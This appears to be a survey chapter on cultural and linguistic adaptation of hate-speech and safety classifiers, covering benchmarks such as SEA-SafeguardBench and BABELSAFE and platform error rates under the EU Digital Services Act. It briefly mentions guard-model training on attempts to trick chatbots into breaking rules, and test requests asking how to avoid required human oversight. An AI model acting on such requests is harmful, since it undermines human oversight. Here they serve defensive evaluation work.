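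### Three different mistakes

A wrong verdict about a norm can come from at least three different mistakes, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't separate them. The examples in the table are invented:

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing the norm | In an office that follows the Chinese norm, the model accepts the employee's proud reply to the manager | False negative |
| Applying a norm in the wrong place | The model flags the same reply between two friends | False positive |
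| Treating a description as approval | The model flags "In some families, the daughter-in-law eats last" as if the speaker recommended it | False positive |

Delphi's answer about eating with the left hand seems to come simply from missing information about the norm. The simplest check is to ask the model what the norm is. If it answers correctly but still rates a breach as acceptable, the error has another cause.

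A tester can detect the second mistake by keeping the words the same and changing the setting. This mistake often occurs with the first, because a model that doesn't know the local norm may use one from another country. In Ramezani and Xu's example, the model is asked whether Polish people smile a lot when they meet. It answers that they smile warmly and maintain eye contact, but the benchmark's answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact. GPT-5.6 Terra may have made a similar mistake when it flagged religious advice about modesty that Arabic-speaking annotators had accepted.

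Testing for the third mistake requires pairs of sentences in which one describes a norm and the other endorses it, such as "In some families, the daughter-in-law eats last" and "A daughter-in-law should eat last". Cheng and colleagues guard against this mistake by telling their judge to count only replies that encourage, validate or justify a breach. The instruction for building Eagle covered only whether a text was problematic in terms of bias, toxicity or morality, so a reply that described a stereotype to explain it could have ended up in the dataset.

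The closest measurements come from the functional tests of counter-speech, where o3-mini wrongly flagged most of the Tagalog sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. Descriptions of norms may be harder to classify, because they often don't condemn anything explicitly. "In our family, wives obey their husbands" could be a complaint, a neutral report or an instruction to a new bride, and only the rest of the conversation would show which.

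## Adapting a detector to local rules and norms

When a detector misjudges local speech because it lacks the local rule, developers can train it on regional examples, write the rule into its instructions, name the country, break the definition into questions, or have it predict how a chosen group of people would judge the text. Most of these methods have brought measurable gains, but all require someone to decide whose rule the detector should follow.

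### SEA-SafeguardBench

Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested how well models recognise harmful prompts and replies in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. Every item also has an English version, which helps to separate difficulty with the language from difficulty with the subject. The benchmark has three parts:

- The general part takes 600 prompts and replies from three English benchmarks. Annotators edited machine translations of them into each language.
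- For the in-the-wild part, native speakers chose 1,338 local topics, such as festivals and public figures, and wrote safe and harmful prompts about the same subjects.
- The content-generation part starts from lists of things people should not do in each country. Templates turned these into requests, for example for an article encouraging the act, and GPT-4o wrote the replies.

Four annotators labelled each item in the content-generation part safe, sensitive or harmful, and items without a clear majority were labelled "sensitive". Some supposed taboos turned out to be acceptable. For example, a newsletter telling people in Myanmar that they may touch monks without permission was labelled "safe", but Llama Guard 3 8B flagged it.

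The table shows average precision on prompts, in percent, for five of the 24 systems with published results. The averages cover all 24, and the last row shows what a random ranking would score:

| System | General, English | General, regional languages | In the wild, English | In the wild, regional languages | Content generation, English | Content generation, regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
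| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 92.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 65.2 | 59.7 |
| SEA-LION v4 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 65.4 | 64.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 55.0 | 45.9 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 88.0 | 78.3 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| Average of 24 systems | 87.9 | 82.5 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 51.7 | 46.1 |
| Random ranking | 58 | 58 | 50 | 50 | 22 | 22 |

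Switching from English to a regional language lowered scores by about 5 or 6 points in every part. Local names and festivals lowered scores only slightly when the prompt's intention was clear. Scores were about 36 points lower on content generation than on the general part. Tasawong and colleagues attribute this gap to a poor understanding of local taboos.

The taboo requests are clearly harder, but that comparison exaggerates the difference, because the score for random ranking also falls by 36 points. In English, the average system covers 71% of the distance between random and perfect ranking on the general part and 38% on content generation.

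About half of the content-generation prompts are labelled "sensitive". The researchers counted these prompts as safe, because a chatbot can still answer them carefully, but counted sensitive replies as harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B misclassified over 99% of the pairs with a safe prompt and a harmful reply, but in most of those pairs both the prompt and the reply were labelled "sensitive". The result mainly shows that the model accepts material that local annotators found delicate or disagreed about. It accepted this material with high confidence, as did the other two models whose scores the researchers examined.

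### Training on regional data

The most direct way to adapt a detector is to fine-tune a guard model on examples from the region. CultureGuard, a multilingual dataset and guard model from 2025, did this with safety data adapted to local harms. *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reused part of that data for ten Indian languages, fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on about 25,000 examples per language. The examples covered general harms, cultural harms such as caste abuse, and attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

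IndicGuard's macro-F1 was about 0.056 higher than CultureGuard's on average. It also worked on six languages that were not in its training data, with macro-F1 on prompts ranging from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali. Earlier experiments with clusters of related languages also found that training can carry over from one language to another.

It is less clear that IndicGuard learned much about local culture. Its cultural examples came from a Hindi dataset, which the researchers machine-translated into Tamil and the other languages. The test data came from the same process, which favours IndicGuard over CultureGuard. Bramhecha and colleagues also report that each kind of training data improved the model, but their table compares results on different kinds of test data and doesn't show how the model would perform if it were trained without the cultural examples.

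A more serious problem is that the reported false positive rate may be wrong. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard flagged none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution. Their percentages fit a count of only one harmless prompt out of 450, but the standard XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. IndicGuard flagged 263 prompts in total. If the researchers used the standard test, at least 63 of those were harmless, and the false positive rate was at least 25% instead of zero.

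Even a well-made regional dataset goes out of date. Bramhecha and colleagues acknowledge that IndicGuard may miss new slang and changes in regional politics. Correcting this requires collecting new examples and retraining.

### Giving the model a written policy

A policy-reading model receives the rules together with the text, so the operator can change a rule without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, works this way. *SafePyramid* (2026) describes putting the policy in the developer section of the input and the conversation in the user section. Some guard models with built-in categories can also use a substitute policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave one of them, Shieldstral, the full policy of the social network Bluesky and asked it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm. A post counted as safe if all ten scores were below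 0.5.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested policy-reading in 13 language settings. The researchers had GPT-5 extract rules from 17 laws, drafts and guidelines, keeping each rule in its original language. They then used other prompts to generate requests that broke a rule and similar requests that didn't. Some requests were plain, while others hid the violation in professional or bureaucratic language. The test also included chatbot replies close to the line between safe and unsafe.

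The rules are about AI and come from sources such as the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. A typical violation is asking how to avoid required human oversight, so the results don't show whether a model can apply Germany's or India's law on hate speech. Five language models labeled each item, and an item stayed in the dataset only if at least four agreed. Individual human annotators agreed with these labels 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% on replies.

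Zhao and colleagues also trained their own guard model, BabelGuard, partly on requests built from the same rules as the test. To see whether it could apply a new rule, they left 10% of the rules out of an early version's training. The table shows F1:

| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, no rule supplied | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, rule supplied | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
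| BabelGuard 7B, rule supplied | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Early BabelGuard 7B, untrained rules, not supplied | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Early BabelGuard 7B, untrained rules, supplied | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Qwen3Guard's low scores are unsurprising, since its built-in categories weren't written for these regulations and it wasn't given the rule. The last two rows are better evidence because they compare the same model with and without the rule. Supplying the rule raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.17 and reduced false positives, so the model could use a rule it hadn't been trained on. But the new rules came from the same regulations as the training rules, and Zhao and colleagues say that adapting to an entirely new regulatory system remains an open problem.

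gpt-oss-safeguard 20B found 94% of the violations in plain requests but wrongly flagged 27% of the acceptable ones. On disguised requests, it flagged almost no acceptable ones and missed 28% of the violations. It also took 13 seconds per text on the researchers' hardware, compared with 1.5 seconds for BabelGuard 7B and 0.3 for Qwen3Guard 8B. A platform with millions of posts a day could probably afford to use such a slow model only on a small share of them.

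*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that pasting rules into a general model's instructions doesn't control its behaviour reliably, and that good test results can't guarantee good governance. It also argues that people should be able to appeal when their posts are removed, and that a model can't take responsibility for the decision. The paper therefore recommends using models only to assist human decisions.

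### One post under two policies

*CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard that lists violating and allowed content for each category. The same layout works for local rules. Suppose someone posts, "Monks who own sports cars are frauds. Stop giving them alms." Here are two invented policies:

| | Debating forum | Temple's discussion group |
|---|---|---|
| Violating content | Insults to people because of their religion | Insults to monks or worshippers; calls to withhold alms |
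| Allowed content | Criticism of beliefs, institutions and the conduct of religious leaders | Questions about doctrine; reports of court cases |
| Correct verdict | Allowed | Violation |

Under the forum's policy, the model has to identify the target of the attack and the reason for it. The post accuses some monks of fraud because of their wealth, which counts as criticism of religious leaders' conduct. Under the temple group's policy, the reason doesn't matter, and the post breaks the rule twice, by insulting monks and by telling people to withhold alms.

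The pair is also a useful test, because a model that gives the same verdict under both policies must be wrong under one of them. It may be applying its default standard for acceptable speech instead of the policy. If the post is changed to "Buddhists are frauds", it should violate both policies.

"Monks are frauds" is harder to classify. It could be criticism of religious leaders or an insult to people because of their religion, and the forum's policy doesn't specify which rule takes priority. The forum's owners have to decide that and add a line to the policy, because a better model can't fix the gap.

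### Naming the country

A shorter instruction is to name the country and ask the model to consider its norms. Tasawong and colleagues tried this on their content-generation prompts. SEA-LION v4, a model with extensive training on Southeast Asian text, gained 7.3 points of average precision in the regional languages. Llama 3.3 70B lost 2.7 points and GPT-4o lost 1.5. On replies, all three improved, by 3.2, 0.9 and 0.6 points respectively.

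The researchers conclude that a country's name helps only if the model already knows the culture. This is plausible because the name contains no information about the norm itself, but three models are too few to establish it. Earlier evidence is also mixed. *Hate Personified* (2024) recommends geographical cues to bring models' labels closer to human ones, though some models benefited more than others. On the CREHate posts, naming the country did not help GPT-4.

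A platform also has to know which country to name. *Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (2025) asked three models to infer the place from comments translated into English. DeepSeekCoder 6.7B was right for 63 (24%) of the 265 comments it had correctly identified as hateful, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing among the five regions in the data. The models are old, two were designed for computer code, and translation removed the best clue, the original language. A platform would usually have that and perhaps the user's location.

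The language of the instructions also affects a detector's errors. Models in *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tended to give generic answers when prompted in English, and they labelled too many statements as stereotypes in every language. Translating the instructions can cause a different error. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), native-language prompts made some models flag memes for a single slang or aggressive word, even when the meme was harmless or sarcastic. The choice of language hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

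A country may also be too broad a category. *Seeing Hate Differently* (2025) reports that annotators from Singapore agreed less with one another about hate speech than they did with annotators from the United States. An instruction to judge "as a Singaporean would" therefore doesn't identify one standard.

### Splitting the definition into a checklist

Girón and colleagues developed a ten-question checklist that separates what a text contains from whether a rule forbids it. The language model answers each question in a separate call and is never asked whether the text is hate speech. The answers form one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and the decision tree learns from labelled texts which patterns to flag.

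In principle, this makes it easy to adapt a detector to local rules. One country's tree could flag only speech that both targets a protected group and calls for violence, while another's could flag any insult to a protected group. The language model's answers would stay the same, and only the tree would need new labels.

Girón and colleagues tested the method across datasets rather than countries. With language models of at least 3 billion parameters, it nearly always ranked texts better than asking the model directly. On HateXplain, for example, it raised the AUC of Gemma 3 12B from 0.66 to 0.83. The comparison favours the checklist because, unlike the direct question, it came with examples and used a tree trained on labels from other datasets.

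Fine-tuning did better than the checklist when the training and test texts came from the same dataset. With Mistral 24B on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, AUC was 0.91 after fine-tuning and 0.84 with the checklist. On other datasets, the results were mixed, but the checklist's performance usually dropped less. With the checklist, a moderator can also see which answers led to a decision.

The tree's main limit for local norms is the choice of questions. None of the ten covers insults to a monarch or mockery of a religious ritual. Two texts with the same ten answers always get the same verdict, so more local labelling cannot help the tree distinguish them. Someone with local knowledge would have to add a question.

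### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the operator choose whose judgment to predict. The model learns how each annotator in a dataset tends to label texts. The operator then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them women. The software selects matching annotators, predicts how each would label a new text and combines the predictions.

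Suppose the model predicts that a member of the group under attack has a 0.8 probability of flagging a comment, and anyone else a 0.3 probability. If two of the twelve jurors belong to the group, the expected share of votes to flag the comment is (2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3) / 12 = 38%. If six do, it is 55%. The operator's choice of jury would therefore probably change the verdict on the same comment, even if nobody's opinion changed.

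In Gordon and colleagues' evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The choice of jury therefore affects the classifier's decisions, but whether the new ones were better depends on who should have been on the jury.

The method needs many labels from each kind of annotator and information about who they are. *Seeing Hate Differently* notes that this information is often incomplete and that few annotators share the same combination of traits. It tries to fill the gaps by passing labels from a specific combination of traits to the broader groups that contain it. The attempt to model 106 individual annotators in HateXplain lowered accuracy on disputed posts, which suggests that people's separate standards are hard to learn from sparse data. A jury of predicted votes can also misrepresent a group whose members disagree with one another, as the annotators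 of reclaimed slurs did.

### What adaptation can repair

Adaptation works best when people agree on the rule and the model doesn't know it. Llama Guard 3 8B accepted a request for ways to violate Myanmar's alms-giving traditions, although the request's local label was "harmful". Regional examples or a written explanation could plausibly fix this error. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) supplies this kind of knowledge when a comment is judged. GPT-4o writes a note on the comment's cultural background, several language models judge the comment, and human moderators from outside the culture handle cases where the models disagree. The note has to be accurate, because these moderators may not be able to spot a mistake in it.

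Better policies can clarify unclear rules, and a new threshold can correct a model that flags too much or too little. But other conflicts would remain even if the model predicted local judgments perfectly.

A local majority may approve of abuse. If 80% of a country's annotators regard an insult to a religious minority as fair comment, a detector that accepts the insult will be scored as correct, and members of the minority will still have to read it. Adding more local data would only fit the detector more closely to the majority's view.

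Law and custom can also conflict. Tasawong and colleagues explain that in Thailand, insulting the royal family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal but some people find it inappropriate. A detector trained on what people find inappropriate would flag some lawful criticism, while one trained only on the law would accept posts that many users want removed.

Finally, the speaker and the audience may live under different norms. A Thai student in Berlin might criticize the monarchy in a post that friends in both Bangkok and Berlin read. The platform could apply the rules of either place, or hide the post only in Thailand. That may satisfy Thai law, but it also keeps the post from the people it mainly concerns.

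### Whose norms should apply

One answer is a single worldwide standard based on human rights, usually drawn from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined. Article 19 protects freedom of expression and allows only restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for a listed purpose. Article 20 requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Such a standard gives minorities some protection that doesn't depend on local approval, and gives platforms a reason to refuse governments that want their critics silenced.

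Critics reply that there is less agreement than there appears to be. The United States accepted the treaty with a reservation to Article 20, and that article doesn't mention hatred of women or gay people. The treaty also binds states, not companies. Its terms are too general to settle most decisions about individual posts, so a company's staff in California may end up filling in the details.

Defenders of a common minimum standard can answer that it need not settle every post. The Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 United Nations document, lists context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of harm as factors for courts to consider. Under this one standard, the same words can be incitement in one country and merely offensive in another. This answers the objection that a common standard ignores local conditions, but someone still has to judge what those conditions are.

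The first argument for national rules is their legitimacy. Citizens of a democracy can vote out the people who wrote a speech law, challenge the law in court and appeal against a decision, but they can do none of this with a company's policy. National law can also reflect a country's history, as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial does.

Many governments are not democratic, and even elected ones can use speech laws against minorities and opponents. An accurate detector would make such laws easier to enforce. Supporters of national rules can reply that a company should demand a court order, read the law narrowly, hide posts only in the country concerned and publish the government's request. These precautions help where courts are independent, but a court order may offer no protection where they aren't.

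The third option is to let each community write its own rules, so the temple group and the debating forum can have different ones. Members know context that outsiders lack, such as whether a slur is meant as friendly, and people who dislike the rules can often leave. Written policies make this easier because a small group can now give a model its rules without labelling thousands of posts.

Some communities exist to abuse other people. Stormfront, whose posts Girón and colleagues used as test data, is a white supremacist forum, and a detector that followed its members' norms would accept much of the racism there. The people targeted never agreed to those rules and can't avoid the consequences by staying away from the forum. The best reply is to let communities make rules stricter than a shared minimum but never looser. This deals with Stormfront but leaves open who sets the minimum. It would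 also stop a community from permitting a reclaimed slur if the minimum banned the word outright.

A platform can combine all three by setting a narrow worldwide minimum, hiding some posts where national law requires it and letting communities add their own rules. This seems more workable than any of them alone, because most disagreements about manners and taboos can then stay local, but the hardest conflicts remain. For example, SEA-SafeguardBench gives the label "harmful" to a blog post telling people in Myanmar that criticising Buddhism is acceptable. A human rights standard would normally protect the post. A Buddhist community could exclude it from its own pages, but if the government ordered the platform to hide it from everyone in the country, the platform would have to break its own minimum standard or defy the order.

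## Error rates of automated moderation on large platforms

On a large platform, a classifier usually makes only the first decision about a post, and a moderator, an appeal or an outside body can later reverse it. Platforms and regulators publish figures from several stages of this process. Most of these figures cover only some of the mistakes, and a few do not measure mistakes at all.

### From the first score to outside review

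Suppose someone comments on a football video that a Black player looks like a monkey. In the European Union, the comment can go through four stages:

1. A classifier scores the comment. Depending on the score, the platform removes it automatically, sends it for review or leaves it up.
2. A human moderator or, increasingly, a language model reviews the uncertain cases and the comments that users report.
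3. The author can appeal to the platform against a removal, and a user who reported the comment can appeal against a decision to leave it up.
4. Either of them can take the dispute to court or to an independent settlement body, such as Appeals Centre Europe.

The rights in the last two stages come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The law allows automated moderation and sets no staffing levels, but platforms need qualified staff for complaints, according to *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*.

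| Published figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of removals made automatically | Neither kind of error |
| Share of removals made before a user report | Neither kind of error |
| Precision | False positives among removed posts |
| Recall | False negatives, if the test includes posts that nobody flagged |
| Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts | Violations that all the stages missed or caught late |
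| Reversed removals | False positives among the removals that users appealed |
| Reversed decisions to leave posts up | False negatives among the posts that users reported and disputed |

According to Social Media Today, 96.3% of the content TikTok removed for breaking its rules came down before a user reported it. The figure is not a detection rate, because it leaves out rule-breaking posts that TikTok never removed.

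### The first harmonised EU reports

Platforms must publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Until recently, each platform chose its own definitions, and TikTok's figures suggest that this choice can greatly affect the results. In its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023, TikTok counted a removal as an error if it reinstated the post after an appeal, and reported an accuracy of about 94%. In its *DSA Transparency report* for the next quarter, it counted every decision that was "upheld or maintained" as accurate, which could include wrong removals that nobody contested, and reported accuracy rose to 98.6%. By the first half of 2025 it was 99.2%, according to TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

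Transparency reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now follow a common template. The first reports to use it came out in February 2026 and cover July to December 2025. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the change as a way to compare platforms. In its new report, TikTok put the precision of its automated decisions at 97.6%, according to Social Media Today.

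This precision does not show how many violations the system missed. Suppose the system acted against 1,000 posts, 976 of them correctly. It would have missed 124 violating posts if the platform had 1,100 in total, and 9,024 if it had 10,000.

The template also requires recall. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures that eight platforms reported. If accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (R) all describe the same set of decisions, they also determine what share of the items in that set, r, broke the rules. The share of wrong decisions is the sum of misses and wrongly flagged items:

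1 − A = r(1 − R) + rR(1 − P) / P

Solving for r gives:

r = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
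| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Over 100% (impossible) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 59% |

(For Facebook and Instagram, the calculation assumes that they rounded accuracy to the nearest percentage point.)

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have the lowest recall. They seem to have measured it on user content in which violations were rare, as they are on a real platform. TikTok, X and Pinterest seem to have used material that mostly broke the rules. One likely explanation is that they counted mainly content that a person or an automated system had already flagged.

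TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of violating content that its automated systems acted on without human review. "Recall" here therefore probably means the share of TikTok's removals that software made alone, which leaves out violations that both the software and the moderators missed. The 96% in the last column fits this, since TikTok removes only about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

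Facebook's 52% therefore doesn't show that it misses more than TikTok. Facebook may have used a more demanding test. The implied shares also mean little if a platform averaged its figures across countries or took them from different samples. Snapchat must have done something like this or made a mistake, because its three figures can't all describe the same set of decisions.

YouTube's recall for user content is so low that a system that removed nothing would have been almost as accurate. The cause is unclear, but YouTube may have counted violations in an unusual way, since it also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative.

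### Accuracy by language

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven, although they write elsewhere in the paper that LinkedIn reported by country. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

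The study tabulates only overall values, so it doesn't show how much accuracy differs between languages. Country figures are a poor substitute, because Belgium has three official languages and many people in Germany post in Turkish or Arabic. Even full compliance would leave out Turkish and Arabic, which aren't official EU languages.

Outsiders can't easily fill the gap using the EU's public database, where platforms submit a record of each moderation decision. *Trading nuance for scale* points out that the law doesn't require platforms to report the language of the content they moderated.

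The database also conflicts with the reports. TikTok reported taking 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database has 169 million. YouTube reported 30 million for user content, but the database has 0.17 million. X recorded almost all its decisions as manual even though it made them on the day the content was posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Researchers therefore can't rely on the database to compare the errors of software with those of human moderators.

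### What reversed decisions reveal

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users choose which decisions to appeal, so the error rate across all decisions may not be 30%.

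The share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals, so it can differ from the share of removals that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If users appeal 40% of the wrongful removals and 10% of the correct ones, the platform receives 40 + 90 = 130 appeals. With perfect review, 40 of these would succeed, or 31%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. If users appealed both kinds of removal at the same rate, 10% of appeals would succeed.

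Dividing reversals by all removals gives a lower bound instead. In the example, this is 40 / 1,000, or 4%, which leaves out the 60 users whose posts were wrongly removed but who never appealed. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review. If the reinstatements were correct, roughly 5% or more of the removals were mistakes. A 5% error rate is twice the rate implied by TikTok's European precision figure, although the worldwide total includes removals by human moderators.

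The Commission's total covers suspended accounts as well as posts, all kinds of violation, and decisions by both people and software, so it is weak evidence about hate speech classifiers in particular. It does show that platforms later withdrew tens of millions of their own decisions.

Outside settlement bodies reverse an even larger share of the decisions they review, though they review few. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

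Appeals Centre Europe also hears from people who want a post taken down, so its decisions reveal false negatives. In the year to March 2026, it reviewed about 1,400 decisions to leave up content users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, as Davies reports in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*. The overturn rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube. One case concerned Instagram comments comparing Black footballers to monkeys after a Champions League match.

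These cases are even less typical, because someone had to see the post, report it, learn that the platform had left it up and care enough to take the complaint further. People seldom do this for a borderline joke, so the 70% can't be read as the share of hate speech that platforms miss. The figures also can't be used to rank the platforms, because TikTok users may bring clearer cases than YouTube users.

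The finding is still serious because user reports are supposed to correct the classifier's misses. In roughly 980 cases, the Centre judged that a platform had left up hateful content that broke its own rules, even after a user reported it. Davies's account doesn't separate decisions by moderators from decisions by software.

### The dispute over Meta's new systems

Meta's moderation made many mistakes even before the company began moving more of the work to language models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the precision of removals worldwide at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta also stated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true, since users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items that quarter, and 0.1% of that would be hundreds of millions. In the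 following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the work of outside contractors. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also said the systems could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was around 80 languages.

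*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, instead describes the 90% as the share of human review requests that language models would handle for some types of content. That is a smaller change than replacing 90% of the staff.

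In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's automated moderation systems often removed acceptable posts because they missed nuance, particularly outside English. They also said that mistakes were harder to correct because teams had shrunk (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations.

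Both sides could be right, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language, and the new system is wrong in 8% of cases in the languages that make up 90% of the work and in 15% of cases in the rest. The new system's overall error rate is then 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human reviewers' rate, but users of the smaller languages face 50% more mistakes.

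Even without such differences, the improvement is modest. If reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100, a system that finds 10% more violations with 13% fewer wrongful removals would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. Meta's statement also doesn't give the share of all violations that the systems find. If reviewers find only a small share, a system that finds 10% more would still miss most violations.

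The detailed results Meta has published are of limited help with hate speech. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and also reports good results on scams and impersonation. Recognizing an insult often requires local knowledge that isn't needed to identify a scam such as a fake login page.

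Meta compares its automated moderation systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If it treats the reviewers' decisions as correct, the comparison can't detect mistakes that the reviewers and the systems share. Shared mistakes are a particular risk because, according to The Decoder, the systems learn from past decisions by human reviewers.

The employees' account also has weaknesses, because they see the cases that go wrong and have reason to dislike a new system that is costing their colleagues their jobs. But their complaint about other languages fits the research on language differences, and New America's *Meta's Missteps* had already called moderation outside English a chronic challenge for the company.

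A fair test would give the old process and the new system the same random sample of posts in each language. Several native speakers who knew the local dialect would label the posts without seeing either decision. Meta would then publish false positives and false negatives for each language and type of violation, along with the share of posts on which the speakers disagreed.

Such a test is practical for wrongful removals, since about 700 removals by each system in each language are enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. Missed violations are harder to measure because violations are rare, so the testers would have to sample suspicious posts more heavily and correct for this afterwards. To check the complaint about appeals, Meta could also publish how often users in each language appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed, before and after the change.

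Outside researchers could do some of this, because the DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms, but getting access has been difficult. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had breached the law's transparency obligations, which include giving researchers access to public data.

### Unequal enforcement between languages

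*Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021*, a 2022 report that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, examined the moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts on Facebook and Instagram during the fighting in Israel and Gaza. It found that, relative to the number of users, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content but missed more violations in Hebrew. The rules were the same in both languages, and the difference arose largely because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Some Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

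Human review is also uneven across languages. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU, but six for Estonian and none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Euronews, 2024). These numbers don't measure error rates, and small languages need fewer moderators, but a Maltese speaker who appeals an automated removal may not reach anyone who can read the post. TikTok has since reduced its EU moderation staff to 3,738, and software alone made 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026 (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

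### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into moderation by language models on October 1, 2026. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for evidence on how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, how well they work in low-resource languages, and when they should pass a case to a person. It also asks how outsiders should audit the models and how users should be able to appeal.

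The Board thinks the new systems could prevent wrongful removals, explain decisions better and spare moderators some disturbing material. It also expects that they could improve moderation in low-resource languages, although Meta's employees say the systems do badly in those languages. The risks it lists include bias, invented facts, and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to examine cases that outside researchers can't. It has called for Meta to release the data needed to assess performance. But the Board's own report is meant to guide the whole industry, and the Board didn't promise in its announcement to provide error rates for Meta's system in any language.
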